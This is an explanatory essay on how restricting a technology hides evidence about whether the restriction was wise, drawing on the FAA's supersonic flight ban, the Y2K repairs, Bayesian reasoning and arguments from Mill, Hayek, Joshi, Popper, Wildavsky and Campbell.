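# Whether restricting a technology leaves the evidence needed to judge the restriction

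## What a restriction hides and what it leaves visible

A restriction is a rule or decision that stops or limits an activity. States impose restrictions on their citizens, and companies impose them on their own products. Judging whether a restriction was a good idea requires comparing what happened with the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the restriction. This is hard because a restriction that works prevents most of the events that would have shown how useful or dangerous the activity was. The problem arises for medicines, aircraft, scientific methods and AI models.

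Supersonic flight over the United States is a fairly simple case. In 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over the country without special authorization. The ban was meant to spare people on the ground the sonic boom, the thunder-like crack that an aircraft's shock waves produce. On 30 June 2026 the head of the FAA signed a proposal to replace the ban with a noise limit (AIN, 2026). The FAA aims to finalize the change by mid-2027.

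Five decades of supersonic travel did not take place, so nobody can count the hours passengers would have saved, the airlines that would have lost money on the aircraft, or the households the booms would have woken. The text of the FAA's proposal, *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), contains no figure for the benefit of faster travel. The agency had no data on what it would cost to keep booms off the ground, and asked the public to send some. The only saving it calculated, $2,419,771 over five years, comes from paperwork that operators and the agency would no longer have to do.

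The evidence on noise is little better. Test flights in the 1960s and 1970s provoked a strong public backlash, so the harm was real for the aircraft of that time, but researchers in 1973 could not identify an acceptable level of sonic boom. In 2026 the FAA still lacked the data to say what level people would tolerate, so it proposed limiting the pressure at the surface to 0.11 pounds per square foot, a level at which measurements showed that the boom had effectively disappeared.

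### Four combinations

Suppose that an activity is either harmful or harmless, and that a society either permits it or restricts it.

| | The society permits the activity | The society restricts the activity |
|---|---|---|
| **The activity is harmful** | Harm occurs and people can measure it, together with whatever benefits the activity brings | Little happens. Nobody can point to the people whom the restriction protected |
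| **The activity is harmless** | Little or no harm occurs, and people can measure the benefits | Little happens. Nobody can point to the people who would have benefited |

The two cells on the left look different from each other, so a society that permits the activity can eventually find out which one it is in. The two on the right look almost the same. (The left-hand column is tidier here than in life. Most activities do some harm and some good, and a disease that takes thirty years to develop can escape notice for a long time even when the cause is legal and common.)

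A restriction therefore hides both the benefits it prevents and the harms it averts, so critics have to estimate the first and defenders the second. The two are equally invisible, but it is easy to treat only one as hidden. The economist Friedrich Hayek, for instance, built an argument for liberty on the losses that nobody sees. Observing outcomes only for what is permitted is called one-sided feedback.

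### How much a quiet year proves

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much a restriction can weaken the evidence. Take an activity that people think has a 20% chance of being dangerous. A year then passes without any visible harm. The revised probability of danger is

P(dangerous | quiet year) = 0.2 × P(quiet | dangerous) ÷ [0.2 × P(quiet | dangerous) + 0.8 × P(quiet | safe)]

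If the activity is safe, a quiet year is certain with or without a ban, so P(quiet | safe) = 1. If the activity is dangerous, a quiet year is still very likely under a ban, say 0.99, with the remaining 0.01 allowing for people who break the rule. A quiet year then lowers belief in the danger from 20% to only 19.8% (0.198 ÷ 0.998). If the activity is dangerous and the society permits it, the danger will probably become visible, so the probability of a quiet year is lower, say 0.3. Belief then falls from 20% to about 7% (0.06 ÷ 0.86).

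On these numbers, and assuming each year is independent, about 120 quiet years under the ban would lower belief as much as one quiet year without the ban. If nobody broke the ban, no number of quiet years would change belief.

Permitting the activity provides evidence faster, but it raises the chance of a harmful year from 0.2% under the ban to 14% (0.2 × 0.7). Whether the faster evidence justifies that risk depends on how bad the harm would be and whether anyone could undo it, which the formula leaves out. The advantage of permission also depends on the 0.3 probability of a quiet year if the activity is dangerous and permitted. If the danger is a rare catastrophe that would strike about once a century even with the activity in full use, that probability rises to 0.99, the same as under the ban, and a year of permission provides no more evidence than a year of the ban.

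### The preparedness paradox and the year 2000

The preparedness paradox is that successful prevention makes the danger look exaggerated. In the example above, someone makes this mistake if they see a quiet year under a ban and lower their estimate to 7%, as though there had been no ban. The evidence supports lowering it only to 19.8%.

The standard illustration is the year-2000 problem, or Y2K, which led to repairs rather than a restriction but left the same gap in the evidence. Programmers had long stored years as two digits, so software could mistake 2000 for 1900. American government and business spent about $100 billion finding and fixing such faults, and very little went wrong when the date arrived. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, mentions hundreds of faults since 1 January, most of them quickly corrected and none seriously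 disruptive. The committee added that the full extent would probably never be known, since companies and countries had no incentive to report their failures.

*What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) argues that little went wrong because the repairs worked, not because there had been little to repair. Thomas had led year-2000 consulting internationally for Deloitte & Touche, so he knew the work from the inside but also had some stake in its reputation. His best evidence comes from organizations that set their clocks forward as a test. When a Swedish nuclear utility did this in mid-1998, the reactor's computers failed to recognize the date and shut the reactor down. When Chrysler did it at an assembly plant in 1997, the security system would let nobody in or out. Some faults also escaped repair. From January 2000, software at nine British hospitals miscalculated women's dates of birth,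 and more than 150 pregnant women received wrong test results. Some who were at high risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome were told they needed no further testing.

The Australian economist John Quiggin, a public sceptic before 1 January 2000, pointed in *The Y2K scare* (2005) to places where people had repaired little. Italy's official year-2000 body first met in February 1999, and the country repaired only critical systems. Many schools and small businesses did less. All of them had few problems, if any. These cases provide evidence about whether more extensive repairs were needed, which a quiet outcome in a well-prepared country cannot provide. Even the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem called the low level of disruption abroad "somewhat surprising".

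Thomas's explanation was that late starters benefited from everyone else's work. Suppliers had already corrected their products, and automated tools had cut the cost of repairs from a dollar or two per line of code to a few pennies. Quiggin had already rejected this argument in 2005. He thought it contradicted the claim that engineers had to check huge numbers of individual devices, and he asked why Australia should not have copied Italy. The first objection seems strong, but the second is weaker because late starters can only copy work that someone else has already done.

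The clock tests show that particular faults were real and sometimes serious, but not that hunting for every fault in advance was cheaper than fixing things as they broke, the approach Quiggin proposed for all but a few critical systems. Testing also undercut some of the alarm. In late 1998 and early 1999, forecasts put the failure rate of embedded chips (those built into lifts, pumps and other equipment) at 2 to 3%. By the last quarter of 1999, analysis of test results had brought the forecast down to 0.001%, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. Repairs to critical systems were probably worthwhile and much of the remaining money was probably wasted, but nobody can say how much was well spent or how much was wasted.

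Nobody in authority tried very hard to find out whether the Y2K work had been necessary. A House subcommittee concluded that the federal money had been well spent. According to Computerworld's *Congress* (2000), it reasoned that private companies had spent heavily too, so the work must have been necessary. But managers in those companies were also guessing, and Quiggin noted that their incentives favoured doing the work. A manager who advised waiting risked the blame for any failure, while one who advised a full programme could credit it for a quiet January. So when nothing goes wrong, people can credit needless precautions as easily as they can dismiss necessary ones. Looking back after 25 years in *Y2K*, Quiggin thought it safe to say that the issue would never be resolved.

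### Justified at the time and right in hindsight

Part of the disagreement over Y2K comes from confusing two questions. A restriction or other precaution was justified at the time if it was reasonable given the evidence then available. It was right in hindsight if its results were better than those of the alternative. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem answered the first question when it called the effort "justified", based on testimony and research from 1998 and early 1999. That judgment could be correct even if most of the repairs later proved unnecessary. Quiggin disputed both points, arguing that most of the money was wasted and that the evidence available early in 1999 already favoured the cheaper course.

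A restriction mainly hides evidence about whether it was right in hindsight, because only that judgment requires knowing what would have happened without it. People can still check whether it was justified at the time, because that depends on forecasts, tests and arguments that were already on record.

That separation holds for the original decision, but it starts to fail once a restriction has been in force for some years, because keeping it is a new decision that people must make on the evidence they have by then. In 1973 the FAA had evidence of the backlash against its test flights, but it could not tell a tolerable boom from an intolerable one. It asked for information on supersonic aircraft in 1986, proposed limits on their take-off and landing noise in 1990, and withdrew the proposal in 1994 because it wanted more research first. Researchers had little to study because there was no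 supersonic traffic over land. The ban may not fully explain that lack of traffic, since supersonic airliners might have failed commercially anyway, but nobody can now check whether they would have.

### Restrictions on use, research, publication and access

How much evidence goes missing depends on what the restriction forbids. The American supersonic rule restricts use, so engineers could still design aircraft, run simulations and measure shock waves, and the physics advanced. But nobody could learn how the technology would work at scale, including what tickets would cost, how many people would buy them, and how a town would feel about several booms a day. In practice, a ban on use also discourages research, because few investors will pay to develop something they cannot sell.

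A restriction on research leaves less evidence, because it stops the experiments that might have shown whether the danger was real. Its defenders and opponents must rely on theory, results from neighbouring fields and whatever people had found before the work stopped.

When publication is restricted, the evidence exists but only a few people have it. They may know very well whether the secret is dangerous, but outsiders have to trust them, at least until someone else makes the same discovery independently. The people best placed to judge the secrecy are often the ones who decided on it, so their mistakes are harder to catch.

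Restricting access to a technology leaves more evidence than any other kind of restriction, because the technology exists and some people use it. Examples are a medicine that only hospitals may give and an AI model that its developer has built but does not offer to the public. The developer can test the technology, and the permitted users can report what happens. Their experience may still be a bad guide to general use, because whoever grants access tends to choose careful people with good reasons for wanting it.

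Few restrictions are total. People evade them, regulators grant exemptions, and other countries have different rules, all of which leaves some evidence. But that evidence rarely comes from a fair sample of what the restriction prevents. Someone who breaks a ban may be more reckless than the average lawful user would have been, and having to work in secret can add dangers. Exempted uses, by contrast, tend to be safer than ordinary use would be. The FAA has issued only four special authorizations for supersonic flight, the first in 2003, thirty years after the ban began. One went to Boom Supersonic, which showed in February 2025 that an aircraft can fly faster than sound at a speed and height where the atmosphere bends the boom back upwards before it reaches the ground. But the FAA confines such flights to isolated test areas, so they yield good measurements of pressure and almost no evidence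 of how residents would react.

Foreign aircraft provided a different kind of evidence. When the Anglo-French airliner Concorde flew supersonically over the Atlantic toward American airports, faint secondary booms travelled through the upper atmosphere to the New England coast. Government researchers recorded them with microphone arrays and matched them to individual flights using airline schedules and radar tracks. The FAA drew on that study, published in 1980, and on later NASA test flights when it chose the limit of 0.11 pounds per square foot.

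## The argument from liberty and ignorance

The FAA banned supersonic flight over land to protect people from noise, and the loss of evidence was a side effect. Some philosophers and economists have treated such losses as a reason not to restrict people. They argue that nobody knows enough to say in advance which opinions are false or which activities are worthless, and that a restriction removes the means of finding out. The best-known versions of this argument concern speech and personal conduct, so it is unclear how much of it applies to an aircraft or a drug.

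### Silencing an opinion

John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), asked how much power society should have over the individual. In his second chapter he defended free discussion, even of opinions that almost everybody rejects. His main argument has five steps:

1. Anyone can be wrong, even about things they feel sure of. Every age has held opinions that later ages found absurd.
2. People correct their mistakes through discussion and experience. They need both, because facts rarely explain themselves.
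3. People can therefore rely on an opinion only if others have had every chance to refute it and have failed.
4. Anyone who silences the critics of an opinion removes this reason for relying on it.
5. So anyone who silences an opinion for being false is claiming a certainty that needs no critics, which only an infallible judge could have.

The argument applies even to the best-supported beliefs. Mill wrote that if a law had stopped people from questioning Newton's physics, they could not have trusted it as fully as they did.

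In *On Liberty*, Mill argued that a government may act on an opinion that has survived every challenge, but may not assume that the opinion is true in order to prevent challenges to it. He was answering the objection that governments may suppress opinions they judge dangerous, even though they may be wrong, just as they may tax and fight despite having imposed bad taxes and fought unjust wars. A government can collect a tax while its critics gather evidence that the tax is a mistake, but if it silences them, it may never learn of the mistake.

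The lawyer James Fitzjames Stephen attacked this argument in *Liberty, Equality, Fraternity* (1873). His central objection, which Hrishikesh Joshi quotes from the second edition in *The Censor's Burden*, is that someone may suppress an opinion without claiming infallibility, either "because it is true" or because its truth is doubtful and discussing it seems undesirable. According to Liberty Fund's *Stephen's Critique of Mill's Idea of Liberty* (1993), Stephen valued liberty as a means to the well-being of society and wanted to weigh the advantages and disadvantages of compulsion case by case.

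Mill had already dealt with part of this objection. He wrote that whether an opinion is harmful is itself a matter of opinion, and needs as much discussion as whether it is true. So a government that suppresses an opinion as harmful still has to be right about the harm. But acting on a judgment is different from claiming to be certain of it. Someone who buys fire insurance does not claim to know that the house will burn. A government that estimates a 20% chance of disaster can restrict an activity on that basis while admitting that the activity is probably safe. The charge of infallibility fails against such a precaution. A weaker objection remains, because the government needs some way to learn whether 20% was a sensible estimate, and it will struggle to do so if it silences the people who disagree.

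### Trying out ways of life

In his third chapter, Mill moved from opinions to conduct. He wanted people to be free to try "different experiments of living" so that practice could show what each way of life was worth. *Experiments in Living* (Lee, 2003) excerpts the passage.

Elizabeth Anderson's *John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living* (1991) treats experiments in living as tests of a conception of the good, or a view of what makes a life worth living. Her main example is Mill's life, as Schliesser (2024) recounts in *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living*. Mill's father raised him on the principles of Jeremy Bentham, who held that the good consists of pleasure and that pleasure differs only in amount. Mill then suffered a personal crisis for which Bentham's theory offered no remedy, and Anderson counts this as evidence against the theory. On her account, a conception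 of the good passes the test if the person living by it finds it compelling and can use it to explain and resolve such a crisis.

If Anderson is right, a ban on a way of life prevents people from producing evidence that outside observers could not replace, because part of the result is how that life looks to the person living it. This evidence has weaknesses, though. Mill's crisis had no comparison group, and his father's teaching methods may have caused it more than Bentham's theory did.

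The philosopher Ryan Muldoon extended the idea to politics in 2015. According to Schliesser, Muldoon thinks large social experiments can also test conceptions of the right, meaning the rules under which people with different aims live together. He sees justifying these rules as a continuing process of discovery in which different perspectives compete, and he thinks a society has firmer grounds for its rules when fewer members share one idea of the good life. Experiments can also show why an existing arrangement works. Even defenders of a restriction therefore have a reason to want some exceptions, because without any they cannot tell whether the restriction or something else produced the good results.

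Freedom to experiment does not guarantee useful evidence. Schliesser discusses New Lanark, the Scottish mill village that the industrialist Robert Owen ran in the early nineteenth century. Owen housed and schooled his workers, delayed child labour so that children could learn first, and made a great deal of money from the village. He called New Lanark an experiment and said it had shown his principles to be "universal, and applicable to all times, persons, and circumstances". But he did not share his methods or data in enough detail for others to judge how good the evidence was. His school also taught the villagers his principles from an early age, so their approval would have proved little.

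Mill's argument for experiments does not protect technologies that harm other people. He wanted people to have free scope only "short of injury to others", and his first chapter allows society to use force against someone only to prevent such harm. A supersonic airliner wakes people who are not on board, so its operator cannot claim the protection that Mill gave to an unusual way of life. But Mill did not think that preventing harm to others always justified a ban. In his last chapter he considered poisons, which people buy for useful purposes as well as for murder. He accepted warning labels and suggested that sellers record each buyer's name, the quantity and the stated purpose. Such a rule limits the danger while leaving a record of how people use the product.

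### Losses that nobody can list

Hayek applied the argument from ignorance to everything people do. He started from the fact that each person knows things about their own work and circumstances that nobody else knows. Improvements happen when someone with the right knowledge meets the right opportunity. Nobody can predict who that will be, so nobody can say in advance which freedoms will matter. A freedom that one person in a million uses may benefit everyone else more than a freedom they all use.

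So nobody can list everything lost through a restriction. Hayek wrote in his 1971 essay *Principles or Expediency?*, excerpted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, that "we will rarely know what we lose through a particular restriction of freedom". The authority imposing a restriction aims at a definite result, such as quieter nights, but usually cannot know what it is preventing. If it weighs gains against losses one case at a time, it will count the quieter nights but miss most of the losses. Each restriction will then look better than it is, and a long series of apparently sensible restrictions may do great damage. Hayek therefore wanted governments to follow general principles instead of judging each restriction separately.

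Hayek also imagined a society that allowed only what the best current knowledge approved. Such a society might eventually predict the results of everything it did, and would no longer be disappointed. It would also stop learning, because nothing unexpected would happen. Its members might well take this for success, but they would see only the results of what they allowed and never the results of what they had ruled out.

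The economist David Henderson (Econlib, 2017) admires the argument but thinks Hayek overstated it. In the second chapter of *The Constitution of Liberty*, Hayek wrote that the case for freedom "would largely disappear" if people knew how they would use it. Henderson objects that people without freedom would still be subject to government force, and that a government that knew exactly what they wanted might not give it to them. This seems right, but it doesn't refute Hayek's point about hidden losses. Henderson gives another reason to value freedom, which would apply even if a restriction left perfect evidence about its effects.

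A more serious difficulty is that a restriction also hides the harms it prevents, and ignorance alone gives no reason to expect the unknown benefits lost to exceed the unknown harms prevented. Hayek needed a further premise, that freedom does more good than harm on balance. He presented this as a belief about freedom in general and did not try to prove it for each use.

There is a reasonable argument for that premise, because people can abandon what fails and copy what works. Suppose that an untried technology is equally likely to be good or bad, and that it produces a gain or loss of 1 a year. If people drop a bad technology after one year but keep a good one for twenty, the expected value of trying it is

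0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 1 = 9.5

So trying can be worthwhile even when nobody has any idea whether the technology is good or bad. But if people cannot stop the bad technology, the expected value is

0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 20 = 0

and it becomes negative if the possible harm is larger than the possible gain. Hayek's premise is therefore plausible for things like new shops and new farming methods. It is much weaker for a disease that takes thirty years to appear, or for harm that nobody can reverse. Karl Popper and Aaron Wildavsky, who argued for trial and error, also relied on people's ability to notice failures and correct them.

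Hayek was also only partly right that people overlook the costs of a restriction. A government usually imposes a restriction after people have seen or feared a particular harm, when the harm is vivid and the lost opportunities are invisible. Once the restriction has worked for a few decades, the harm is invisible too, and the preparedness paradox makes it look exaggerated. His warning about neglected costs is therefore more reliable when a government is deciding whether to impose a restriction than when it is deciding whether to lift one.

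### Believing a claim and blocking the evidence against it

Joshi defends a version of Mill's argument that does not depend on infallibility. He argues that blocking all future evidence about a claim requires a good deal more evidence than believing it does, even if the believer knows the claim is true. Someone who knows she is meeting a friend at a restaurant tonight has good reason to drive there, but not to turn off her phone, because the friend may have sent a message.

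Joshi defines censorship as preventing or strongly discouraging people from communicating a sincere claim because of its content. His assumptions favor the censor. She reasons well and has no prejudices, though she can still make mistakes, while the public may reason badly. He then distinguishes narrow from wide censorship. A narrow censor might forbid people to present one particular study as evidence against a medicine's safety, while a wide censor would discourage them from presenting any such evidence.

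Even the narrow censor must have good reason to think that the study does not count against the medicine, and that many people would wrongly think it did. She must also be confident that nobody would learn something else from it, such as the right dose. The wide censor needs all this and must also make a forecast, because she has to rule out evidence that nobody has found yet. Joshi doubts that anyone can make such forecasts about complicated questions. He cites Philip Tetlock's research, in which even experts were often poor at predicting political and social events.

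Both kinds of censorship assume that the public is gullible. Joshi points to psychological research suggesting that people check new claims against what they already believe, and that attempts at mass persuasion often fail. He accepts that a layperson may misread a study that an expert would read correctly, but experts can warn people about a misleading study beforehand. This does less damage than suppressing the study, because a ban that stops bad evidence would also stop good evidence. He admits that such warnings will not always work, and studies of repetition support his caution, since people tend to believe false statements they hear often.

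Censorship also weakens its own justification over time. Suppose that in 1859 a censor had excellent reasons to believe Newton's physics and banned all challenges to it. Researchers would have had little reason to look for contrary evidence, and anyone who found some could not have shared it. Einstein's theory of relativity might never have reached the public. Decades later, people under the ban would have had less reason to believe Newton than the censor had, because they would know the evidence reaching them was incomplete.

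Joshi, in *The Epistemic Significance of Social Pressure*, gives an example of how withholding evidence can mislead people even when they all reason well. Three engineers look after a dam. They all know two reasons to think it will hold, its good materials and its good structure. Each also knows a different reason to think it will break: unusually heavy rain, a faulty spillway or a poorly maintained outlet pipe. Every reason has equal weight. Local politicians are proud of the dam, so nobody wants to share bad news. Each engineer therefore weighs two reasons to think the dam will hold against one to think it will break, and concludes that it will hold. If they spoke freely, they would all know three reasons to think it will break and would conclude that it will.

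The problem here is biased evidence, which is different from scarce evidence. Joshi illustrates the difference with a jar of 100 red and blue marbles. If someone shakes the jar, takes ten marbles from the top and finds that eight are blue, she can be fairly confident that most of the marbles are blue, even though she hasn't seen the other ninety. But if the red marbles are heavier and tend to sink, she can infer much less from the same result.

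Censors often care more about harm than about truth, as Stephen pointed out. Joshi replies, following Mill, that such a censor must still have good evidence that the opinion is harmful. That evidence is hard to get, because nobody can run a controlled experiment on whole societies. It also goes out of date, since a belief that helps a country in wartime may hurt it in peacetime. So people would have to keep discussing whether the belief was useful without being free to discuss whether it was true. Joshi thinks the censor shares the blame if her policy leads people to choose worse actions than they would have with the full evidence. He compares her to a doctor who prescribes a harmful remedy because she skipped the assigned reading at medical school.

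Joshi thinks censorship can sometimes be justified. If a demon would destroy the world unless people suppressed a trivial fact about yesterday's weather, they should suppress it. In real cases, he thinks censorship is easier to justify when its effects are local, when the censor knows far more than everyone else, or when the subject hardly matters. When the purpose is to prevent harm, he weighs the loss of evidence against the harm prevented, which brings him closer to Stephen than to Mill.

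### From speech to technology

Most restrictions on technology leave people free to argue about them. After 1973 any American could say that the supersonic ban was foolish. In this respect the ban was more like one of Mill's taxes than like censorship. But Mill thought that people needed both discussion and experience to correct their mistakes, and a ban on using a technology removes much of the experience.

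Hayek thought this was the greater loss. He believed that new ideas come mostly from people doing things in new ways, so even free discussion would eventually run out of them if nobody were free to act. The supersonic case gives his view some support, since the FAA did not learn from decades of open debate how loud a boom people would accept.

Joshi's argument about decay applies less well to bans on technology. A censor holds back evidence on one side of a question, but a ban on supersonic flight held back evidence on both, because it prevented flights that would have enraged people as well as flights that nobody would have minded. This leaves people with little evidence, but that is not in itself a reason to think the belief behind the ban is wrong.

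Another of Joshi's examples fits technology better. Someone looks out the window, sees rain, and goes down to the basement for a few hours. She gradually loses her justification for believing that it is raining, even though nobody has hidden anything from her, because the weather may have changed. In the same way, the noise of aircraft in the 1960s and 1970s is poor evidence of how loud aircraft designed today would be. The belief behind a technology ban goes out of date mainly because the technology changes, and the ban makes this harder to notice by keeping new versions out of use.

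The harms are also different, since speech usually does harm by persuading someone. Joshi quotes the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who argued in 1972 that the state may not restrict speech merely because listeners might come to believe something false or decide that a harmful act was worth doing. His reason was that citizens must be able to see themselves as equal, autonomous and rational. That reason does not apply to a crashing aircraft or an escaped virus, which can kill people without persuading anyone. Mill's harm principle allows society to intervene in such cases, and the lost evidence becomes one drawback among others.

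Restrictions on research and publication fall in between. They stop people from finding or sharing evidence, so much of Joshi's argument applies to them directly. But they also include the strongest cases for Stephen's objection. A government keeps a nerve agent recipe secret because the recipe is correct, and publishing it would mainly tell people how to make the poison.

It also matters who imposes the restriction. Hayek objected above all to giving one body the exclusive power to stop others from trying. A company that withholds its own AI model has no such power over its competitors, who may release something similar and provide some of the missing evidence. The company's decision can hide as much evidence as a state ban only while nobody else can build a comparable model.

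### Supporting a prohibition that may rest on false assumptions

The philosopher Peter de Marneffe defends the prohibition of heroin in *Epistemic Concerns* (2005), a chapter of *The Legalization of Drugs*, which he wrote with Doug Husak. He concedes that all his key factual assumptions might be false, and that even if they are true he may not be justified in believing them. He leaves that question to social science.

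De Marneffe distinguishes whether a policy is justified from whether a person is justified in supporting it. Only good reasons can justify a coercive policy, and he holds that good reasons consist of true propositions, so false factual assumptions cannot justify heroin prohibition. But a person may be justified in believing those assumptions if the available information gives better reasons to believe them than to doubt them. To be justified in supporting prohibition, the person must also be justified in thinking that the reasons for it outweigh the reasons against it. De Marneffe thinks this judgment is justified if it survives the person's own critical scrutiny, meaning that it keeps seeming correct over time and fits the person's other judgments about how much different reasons weigh.

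This is close to the difference between a restriction that was justified at the time and one that was right in hindsight. It is also a reply to the claim that a government must be certain before it can restrict anything, since legislators have to decide something about heroin and will never have complete information.

Seeming correct over time is a less convincing test of a judgment when the prohibition it supports is already in force. The judgment may pass because it is sound, or because the prohibition has prevented the experience that would have overturned it. Social science can only partly make up for that missing experience, because people who use heroin illegally may be quite different from those who would use it if it were legal.

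Supporters of legalization have the same problem. Their estimates of how many people would use legal heroin, and how much it would harm them, depend on experience that prohibition prevents. If nobody could change the law without first proving those estimates, the existing law would stay in force even if nobody had ever had good evidence for it.

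## The argument from trial and error

A society can deliberately gather some of the experience that a prohibition prevents, by making small changes and reversing those that go badly. Mill and Hayek wanted individuals to be free to try things for their own reasons. The philosopher Karl Popper, the psychologist Donald Campbell and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky were more interested in how public decision-makers can find out that they were wrong.

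### Small changes that people can correct

The rise of fascism, including in his native Austria, and the Second World War led Popper to write about politics, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*. He opposed reformers who wanted to rebuild a whole society from a blueprint. According to the Encyclopedia.com entry *piecemeal social engineering*, he argued that plans on that scale are bound to fail because history is strongly influenced by the growth of knowledge, which nobody can predict.

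Popper proposed instead that a government make a small change, look at the result, and use it to choose the next change. Small improvements can then accumulate, as Econlib's *Fine Tuning Policy* points out. A small change also hurts fewer people if it is a mistake, and its effects are easier to interpret. If a government reforms its taxes, schools and courts in the same year and crime falls, nobody can tell which reform caused the fall. Popper thought people carry out such experiments all the time. Someone who opens a new shop, for example, finds out whether the neighbourhood wants one.

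This method does not favour permission over restriction. A ban on one chemical in one region is as piecemeal as a permit for one aircraft. *Politics between philosophy and polemics* (Cornelissen, 2014) begins a chapter on Popper's proposal with Popper's advice "to look out for our mistakes", which a government can follow whether it is tightening or loosening a rule.

Some changes also give misleading results when tried on a small scale. If a city closes one street to cars, drivers use the next street, so neither street shows what would happen if the city closed its whole centre.

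### Trial without error

Wildavsky (1979) attacked the demand that nobody try a technology until somebody has shown that it will do no harm, which he called "trial without error". He used the phrase as the title of a letter to *American Scientist*, which defended an earlier article against the charge that the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island a few days before had refuted it.

Wildavsky's main point was that people can anticipate a danger only from experience or from theory. If they rule out experience as unsafe, they have only theory left, and they can use it to come up with an endless list of harms. Proving that none of them will happen means excluding them one by one, which is extremely expensive. Meanwhile, the early versions of the technology, which are rarely reliable, never get built, so engineers cannot correct their faults in later versions. Wildavsky concluded that people learn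 to be safe mostly by making errors. He thought the steam engine would never have passed a test that required proof of safety in advance.

He also denied that refusing a technology is the cautious choice. A country that rejects nuclear power must get its energy some other way, and the alternatives have their own dangers and costs, which fall heavily on poor people. So he thought the sensible question was who would bear which risks.

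Wildavsky, who developed the argument in *Searching for Safety*, contrasted anticipation, or preventing harms before they occur, with resilience, the ability to recover from them afterwards. He thought resilience was usually the better strategy. *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, Reason's review of the book, describes the process he favoured as large numbers of people making small forays into the unknown. Some of these end badly, and everyone else learns where the hazards are. Wildavsky accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. He wanted it to guard against the most likely and worst dangers, and to keep enough money and variety in reserve to deal with the rest. He applied this to nuclear power too, and said he would want to limit it if it came to dominate the energy industry.

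This is a good argument against requiring proof of complete safety, but it is weaker against a regulator who asks for some evidence first, such as animal tests or a year of trial flights. Wildavsky also wrote that experimenting on the real world is no riskier than waiting for all the facts before doing anything new. That may be true of most inventions, but he gave no way to tell which ones, and the answer depends on how bad the worst error could be.

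### A restriction is also a trial

Wildavsky wanted people to learn by trying technologies, but a government that restricts one is also trying something. It expects the rule to prevent a certain harm with tolerable drawbacks, and it may be wrong about either. In *Reforms as Experiments*, Campbell (1969) argued that governments should treat all social reforms as experiments, measuring their results and then keeping, changing or dropping them. He thought most programmes ended without an evaluation that anyone could interpret.

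His main example was a restriction, Connecticut's unusually severe crackdown on speeding. Governor Abraham Ribicoff began it after the state's traffic deaths reached a record 324 in 1955. Deaths fell to 284 in 1956, and Ribicoff announced that the programme had saved 40 lives and was "definitely worthwhile".

Campbell and the sociologist H. Laurence Ross found that deaths had often risen or fallen sharply from one year to the next between 1951 and 1959, and that the drop after the crackdown was only slightly larger than several others. The governor had also acted after an exceptionally bad year. When a figure varies by chance, a more ordinary year usually follows an extreme one whatever anybody does, so at least part of the drop of 40 would have happened without the crackdown. Campbell called this a regression artifact and thought it was probably the most common form of self-deception in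 studies of social reform.

He still concluded that the crackdown had done some good. Deaths in Connecticut kept falling after 1956, and faster than in four comparable states. The records also showed harmful side effects that the governor had not mentioned. A larger share of people with suspended licences were caught driving anyway, and judges may have become more reluctant to convict.

The same illusion can arise with any restriction a government imposes after a disaster, because disasters are rare and the next few years will probably pass without another, with or without the new rule.

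Campbell's advice is hard to reconcile with Popper's. Campbell warned that when researchers can compare only with earlier years, they can detect only abrupt and decisive changes, because they can't distinguish the effects of a gradual reform from other slow changes. A step small enough to be safe may therefore be too small to measure. The best answer is probably to make a large change for a limited number of people. For example, people learn more from a full ban in two districts than from a slightly stricter rule across the whole country.

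Campbell also explained why officials avoid such measurements. They usually promise that a reform will work, so a bad result counts against them personally, and "there is safety under the cloak of ignorance". He suggested that politicians commit to solving a problem rather than to one solution. They could try policy A for five years and promise to move to policy B if nothing improved. Presumably with some irony, he advised officials who needed a success, whether or not they deserved one, to start the reform in the very worst year and place.

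### The two-armed bandit

Economists and statisticians model the choice between trying something and leaving it alone as a gambler's choice among slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", whose average payouts are unknown. The gambler can learn about a machine only by playing it, and each play may lose money. With two machines, the problem is called a two-armed bandit. In the simplest version, one machine always pays the same amount, and the gambler has to decide whether to risk playing the other.

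A regulator deciding whether to permit a new activity has a similar choice. Suppose that a ban is worth 0 in every period. The activity is worth +1 a period if it is good and −2 if it is bad, and the regulator thinks there is a 60% chance that it is good. Permitting it for one period has an expected value of

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−2) = −0.2

A regulator who considers only the current period will ban the activity. Nothing then happens to change her estimate, so she makes the same calculation in the next period, bans the activity again, and never finds out whether she was right.

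Now suppose that one period of use reveals for certain whether the activity is good, and that ten more periods follow. If it is good, she permits it for all ten and gains 10. If it is bad, she bans it and loses nothing more. The expected value of the trial, including what she does afterwards, is

−0.2 + 0.6 × 10 = 5.8

The activity is more likely to be good than bad, but the trial could be worthwhile even if it weren't. If p is the chance that the activity is good and T is the number of periods after the trial, the trial has a positive expected value whenever p is above 2 ÷ (T + 3). With no later periods, p has to exceed 67%, so a regulator who ignores the future should ban some activities that are probably good. Looking ten periods ahead lowers the threshold to 15%, which justifies trying many activities that are probably bad.

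*Learning, Experimentation and Information Design* (Hörner and Skrzypacz, 2016), a survey of such models, describes the same gap between short-sighted and forward-looking decisions. It also shows that when several people can learn from each other's trials, each has a reason to wait for somebody else to try first. Countries deciding whether to permit a new medicine may be in this position.

The effect of waiting depends on whether trials tend to reveal successes or failures. If they tend to reveal successes, and players who have made the same observations all act alike, the group experiments no more in total than one player would alone. If they tend to reveal failures, a trial with no failure so far makes everybody more optimistic, so one player may start early to encourage the others. This helps, but Hörner and Skrzypacz find that there is still too little experimenting.

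### A rational learner can settle on the worse option

Even a regulator who takes the future into account might never discover the truth, as the economist Michael Rothschild proved in 1974 by studying a seller who does not know how demand depends on price and can choose from a limited set of prices. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, summarize his result as showing that even a seller who follows the best possible policy cannot be certain of ever learning the true demand. Because the seller values future profits less than present ones, after some disappointing sales, more experiments at a price may cost more than the information is worth. She then stops experimenting and may settle on the wrong price.

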